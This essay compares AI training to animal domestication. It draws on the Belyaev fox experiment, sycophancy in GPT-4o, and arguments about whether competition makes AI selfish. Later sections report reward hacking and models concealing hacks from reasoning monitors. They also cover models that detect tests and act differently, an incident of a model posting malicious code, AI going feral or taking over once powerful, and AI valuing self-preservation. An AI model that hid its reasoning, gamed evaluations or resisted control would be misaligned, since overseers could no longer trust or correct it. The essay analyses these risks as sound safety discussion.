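Selection for pleasing people has already gone wrong at least once. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account, partly attributes the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in a small trial seemed to like it. Selecting for what users enjoyed had produced a model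 that was worse for them, much as buyers' preference for flat faces has produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

### Domestication instead of moral machines

Cowen is making a forecast, but some philosophers propose domesticating AI as an alternative to building moral machines, which would make correct moral decisions by themselves. They argue that human morality includes questioning rules and agreeing on better ones, and that machines cannot meet this standard. Developers could settle for a machine that only follows rules, but it would not be a moral agent.

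Dogs can follow rules without being moral agents. A guide dog learns to stop at the kerb and a pet learns not to bite the postman, though neither knows the reason for the rule. People make the rules, train the dog to follow them, and often have to pay if it hurts someone. Under this proposal, people would likewise decide what AI systems may do and be responsible for the damage those systems cause. The rules would be stricter for more autonomous systems and for those that work with vulnerable people, such as robots that care for dementia patients. If nobody could make a system safe at a reasonable cost, people would ban it, as they ban some dangerous animals.

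Making people liable for their AI systems is sensible even if the comparison with dogs is wrong. But the proposal dates from the time of GPT-3, an early language model, and assumes that AI cannot reflect on the rules it follows. Current models can criticise a rule and suggest a better one, though it is disputed whether they understand rules as people do. The proposal also assumes that people will still be able to make decisions for AI as owners do for dogs, which is in doubt if AI becomes superhuman.

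### Foxes bred for tameness

The best evidence on how quickly selection can make an animal friendly comes from foxes. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev thought that people had selected mainly for tameness in early domestication. He suspected that this selection also produced the floppy ears, curly tails and patchy coats of many domestic animals, because genes that affect behaviour also affect hormones and development. In 1959, he began testing the idea in Novosibirsk, Siberia, with silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox.

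Trut (1999), in *Early Canid Domestication*, described the method and first 40 years of results of Belyaev's fox experiment. Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter tested each pup every month from the age of one month by offering it food by hand and trying to stroke it. At seven or eight months, the team sorted the foxes into classes, from those that fled or bit to those that wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, some foxes were so eager for human contact that the team added a higher class, the "domesticated elite".

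The team let few foxes breed, in later years no more than 4 or 5 percent of the males and about 20 percent of the females. They did not train the foxes and kept the animals' contact with people brief, so that any change in tameness would be genetic. They also gave newborn pups to other mothers and moved embryos between females. They concluded that genes explained about 35 percent of the variation in how defensively farm foxes reacted to people. By the breeder's equation, selection this strict on a trait this heritable would raise average tameness by about 0.6 standard deviations per generation.

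The elite foxes licked experimenters' hands and whimpered for attention. They made up 2 percent of the sixth generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*. Trut reports that their share reached 18 percent by the tenth generation, 35 percent by the twentieth, and 70 to 80 percent after 30 to 35 generations.

#### What critics dispute

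Belyaev started with farmed foxes, although popular accounts often say that he turned wild foxes into pets in about ten generations. Trut herself wrote that his foxes were already tamer than wild ones. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces their ancestors to Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had farmed foxes since the late nineteenth century. A 1922 photograph shows a farmer there holding a fox in his arms. In 1928, the same man supplied 65 pairs to start a fur industry in Russia.

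This history helps explain the speed of the experiment. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* concludes that such a quick response probably relied on genetic differences already present in the first foxes. When Belyaev's institute tried the same with wild-caught river otters, few bred, and according to Lord and colleagues the experiment ended.

The critics also doubt that selection for tameness caused the physical changes. Some of these changes appeared on the Canadian farms long before 1959. White patches appeared in 12 percent of the selected foxes and curled tails in 9 percent, compared with 1 percent of unselected foxes. But both populations were small, so chance could have produced even large differences. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* adds that such traits also appeared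 in foxes the researchers had bred to be aggressive. A preliminary study of skulls, *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes*, found that wild foxes differed more from both groups of farmed foxes than the two farmed groups differed from each other.

*Defining the Domestication Syndrome* disputes the wider criticism, arguing that Lord and colleagues set such strict criteria that they excluded changes found in nearly all domestic animals. Lord, Larson and Karlsson reply in *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome* that the only trait all domestic animals clearly share is tameness, which is part of the definition of a domestic animal.

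Even allowing for these criticisms, strict selection made the foxes much friendlier, and the friendliness was inherited. But the breeders started with partly tame animals and increased a tendency some of them already had. Something similar may happen when developers train a chatbot. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing can already produce both kind and cruel replies, and further training makes the kind ones more common.

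### Breeding and gradient descent

Developers train neural networks mainly by gradient descent. A network contains a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which determine its output. Developers choose a measure of error, such as how badly the network predicts the next word of a text. The training program then calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly higher, which is the slope for that weight, and adjusts the weight in the direction that reduces the error:

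new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a network has a single weight, *w*, and its error is (*w* − 3)². If *w* is 5, the error is 4 and the slope is 2 × (5 − 3), or 4. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 5 − 0.1 × 4, or 4.6, and the error falls to 2.56. The program repeats this until the error is barely falling. In a large language model, it adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way.

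| | Breeding foxes | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| What people judge | How a fox reacts to a person | How well the network's output scores |
| What each step changes | Which genes are common in the next generation | Every weight, by a small amount |
| How precise each step is | People choose the parents, and chance mixes their genes | The program calculates a direction for each weight |
| How long a step takes | About a year | Usually seconds |

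Gradient descent is much more precise and faster than breeding. A breeder who wants a calmer fox has to wait for one to be born, and that fox may also have a weaker jaw. Gradient descent can also give a network complicated ideas. A language model can explain at length what people want from a companion, while no gene in a dog represents that idea. A model can understand what people want and still not aim for it, but developers can at least build on that understanding.

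Training an AI is more like breeding dogs than like evolution in the wild, in that people choose what to reward. The similarity is closest in reinforcement learning, where a model produces whole answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A high score doesn't show how the model got it, so training strengthens whatever led to it, whether the model solved the problem honestly or fooled the grader.

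Gradient descent is precise only at improving the score. One model might never cheat, while another never cheats when it thinks its developers are watching. If the second model thinks they are watching throughout training, both models give the same answers and get the same score. Nothing in the slopes that gradient descent follows would then turn the second model into the first.

### Whether competition would make AI selfish

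Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that AI will become selfish through natural selection. Boudry and Friederich set out and reply to this argument in *The Selfish Machine?*. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble the originals. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three, and that competing companies and governments will adopt whichever systems work best and give them more and more freedom. He expects the winners to be deceptive and hungry for power, as animals that evolved in the wild often are.

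Boudry and Friederich reply that dogs meet the same three conditions, yet most breeds are gentle with people because breeders selected against aggression. Selection tends to produce selfishness when it is blind, meaning that nobody chooses. As long as people decide which AI systems to build and release, they can select for docility.

By the same reasoning, Boudry and Friederich reject the idea that dogs were in charge. They find it "rather gratuitous" to say that the genes of cocker spaniels cleverly manipulate breeders by producing irresistible puppies, because human taste already explains the breed's floppy ears.

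Hendrycks could answer that companies in a hurry will not select for safety. Boudry and Friederich point to aviation, where aircraft kept getting safer amid fierce competition. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, regulators investigate accidents, and the costs of the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. But they acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate, because people use it for so many purposes and understand so little of how it works. Skilful deception by an AI system is also harder to notice than a plane crash, so a system that misleads its users may keep getting good reviews.

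Boudry and Friederich call a system domesticated if people control its reproduction, but they don't claim that this makes it safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich also agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power. They call this "going feral", as domestic animals do when they escape and breed on their own.

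Boudry and Friederich expect selection to remain deliberate if AI systems come to design their successors, because an intelligent system would plan its own development. This counts against Hendrycks's argument, but the result would be good for people only if the first systems already cared about them, since AI systems would choose successors that suited their own goals.

### Whether selection reaches below the surface

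Darwin wrote that man "can act only on external and visible characters," whereas nature can act on every internal organ. So a breeder who wants friendly animals selects for friendly behaviour and has to hope that the rest of the animal changes to match.

Trut found that fox pups from the ordinary farm population began to show fear at about six weeks, and those from the tame population at nine weeks or later. Stress hormones also rose later in the tamer foxes, so selecting foxes only for their behavior had changed their bodies too.

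This probably worked because a fox can't deliberately fake tameness. A month-old pup doesn't know that its reaction to a hand will decide whether it gets to breed, so it will seem unafraid only if it is less afraid, or at least less inclined to show fear. Even so, domestication leaves much of an animal's nature unchanged. An essay in Human Progress defending the view that AI can be docile calls the genetic changes in domestic animals "somewhat superficial". Dogs still bite sometimes, and after thousands of years of breeding, cattle and pigs still fight for their lives at slaughter. The essay argues that developers should go further and build AI with no trace of an instinct for self-preservation.

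#### When training teaches silence

A model may be able to pass a test in ways that a fox can't. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing a program that recognises the test instead of solving the problem.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which the penalty for such behaviour also applied to the written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words connected with hacking became 61 percent less common, but features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model did not disclose rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

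If those features track the number of hacks, 100 hacks at the start would correspond to 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often throughout, so the penalty was probably the cause. This was only one small run, and other models might respond less strongly. Similarly, dog trainers often advise owners not to punish growling, because the dog may stop growling and still bite.

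#### Models that suspect a test

A model can also behave differently when it thinks someone is testing it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reported in December that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment test (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the institute expected.

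The model was right to suspect a test, and the suspicion isn't evidence of bad intentions. People need to know how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If it always thinks someone may be checking, its good behaviour in tests should carry over to real work for as long as the suspicion lasts. But if it can tell tests from real work, the test results show only how it acts when it expects to be checked.

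The institute had already run into this problem when it replayed the July incident in which Claude posted malicious code to a real software project. According to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested. They may have become better behaved or better at recognising a test, and counting attacks cannot distinguish between these explanations.

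Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI might understand how people select AIs and hide its real aims. They reply that only an AI that is already selfish would do this, so the objection assumes what Hendrycks set out to prove. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose argument depends on selection itself creating the selfishness. But even an AI that isn't selfish in this way could have a reason to hide. If training had accidentally given it a lasting aim its developers didn't want, it could protect that aim by seeming not to have it. Boudry and Friederich leave this possibility outside their argument, and they accept that other kinds of catastrophe through deception remain possible.

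### A wolf that outgrew its keepers

Even if people changed the aims of AI systems as thoroughly as they wished, they would have tested those systems only while people had more power. No domestic animal has gained power over the people who bred it. Even horses and cattle, which are much heavier than people, never controlled whether people survived. Domestication therefore provides no example of how a species treats its breeders once it has power over them.

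Selection works on what animals do. As long as no wolf could take over a camp, the wolves that would have done so given the chance behaved the same way as those that would not. People had no way to tell them apart and no reason to try.

Dogs provide some evidence on a smaller scale. A mastiff could kill its sleeping owner before anyone could stop it, yet such attacks are extremely rare. Breeding has evidently produced a restraint that doesn't need constant supervision. But the mastiff still depends on people for food, lives among millions of them, and cannot plan for a life without them. Several of the tame foxes in Novosibirsk escaped for days, and all returned. Trut thought they probably could not have survived in the wild, so they may have come back because they had nowhere better to go.

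A superhuman AI would have none of these limits, and it might care about people in a way that worked well only while it was weak. A dog that became far more intelligent than its owner, but kept its love of walks, games and attention, might look after him devotedly. It might also replace him with someone who threw the ball all day, or alter him so that he wanted to throw it all day. Breeders never had to decide which of these behaviors they were selecting for.

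The Mamluks of Egypt are a closer case, though they were not domesticated. Egypt's sultans bought them as boys from abroad and raised them as soldiers. In 1250 the Mamluks killed the sultan and took power. They had ordinary human ambitions that no one had bred out of them, so their revolt is weak evidence of what a well-trained AI would do. But the sultans had trusted their loyalty enough to build an army on it, and that loyalty failed once the Mamluks were the strongest force in the country.

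Developers could try to avoid a sudden test of this kind by increasing a system's power gradually and checking its behaviour at each stage. This would be better than no checks, and breeders never had the chance to do it. But developers cannot rehearse the last step, when people can no longer take the power back.

### People who are already attached to AI

Cowen's other prediction, that people would grow fond of chatbots, has largely come true. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (404 Media, November 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 percent had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness, though lonely people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot. About 93 percent of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship.

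Chatbots achieved this without babyish faces, which suggests that attention and apparent understanding can be enough. But the survey measured what young people got from AI, and someone can talk to a chatbot every night without wanting anything for the chatbot's sake.

The campaigns to save GPT-4o come closer to care. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some saying they had lost a friend, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT the following month. Users campaigned again, but the company went ahead. It said only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

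Some of the campaigners wanted their companion back, and some thought the model itself deserved to continue. Their affection helped keep GPT-4o available for another six months. A family that loves an old dog can keep paying for its food, but GPT-4o's users did not own the model and could not keep it running once OpenAI decided to stop. People's care protects a dog or an AI much less when they don't own it.

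On 8 October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, which is meant to protect them for their own sake. The ban took effect on 12 November. Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026) reports that it covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter in themselves, so the ban is a precaution. It places little burden on users, since few need to be cruel to a chatbot.

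Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting their welfare "very dangerous" because he expects models that learn in training that their welfare matters to become very hard to control, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake* (December 2026). A ban on cruel users does not require a company to teach its models this, although future models may learn of the ban. His worry applies more directly to training that encourages a model to value its own survival, which a breeder of docile AI would want to avoid.

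Affection for AI is also a risk, even if no AI is conscious. Domestication works only if people are willing to get rid of dangerous animals, but owners of a dog that has bitten someone often plead for its life. A company that finds a serious fault in a popular model may have to withdraw it while many users insist that it is their friend. Withdrawing a model will be harder the more lovable it is, and a model that people have selected for pleasing them is likely to be very lovable.
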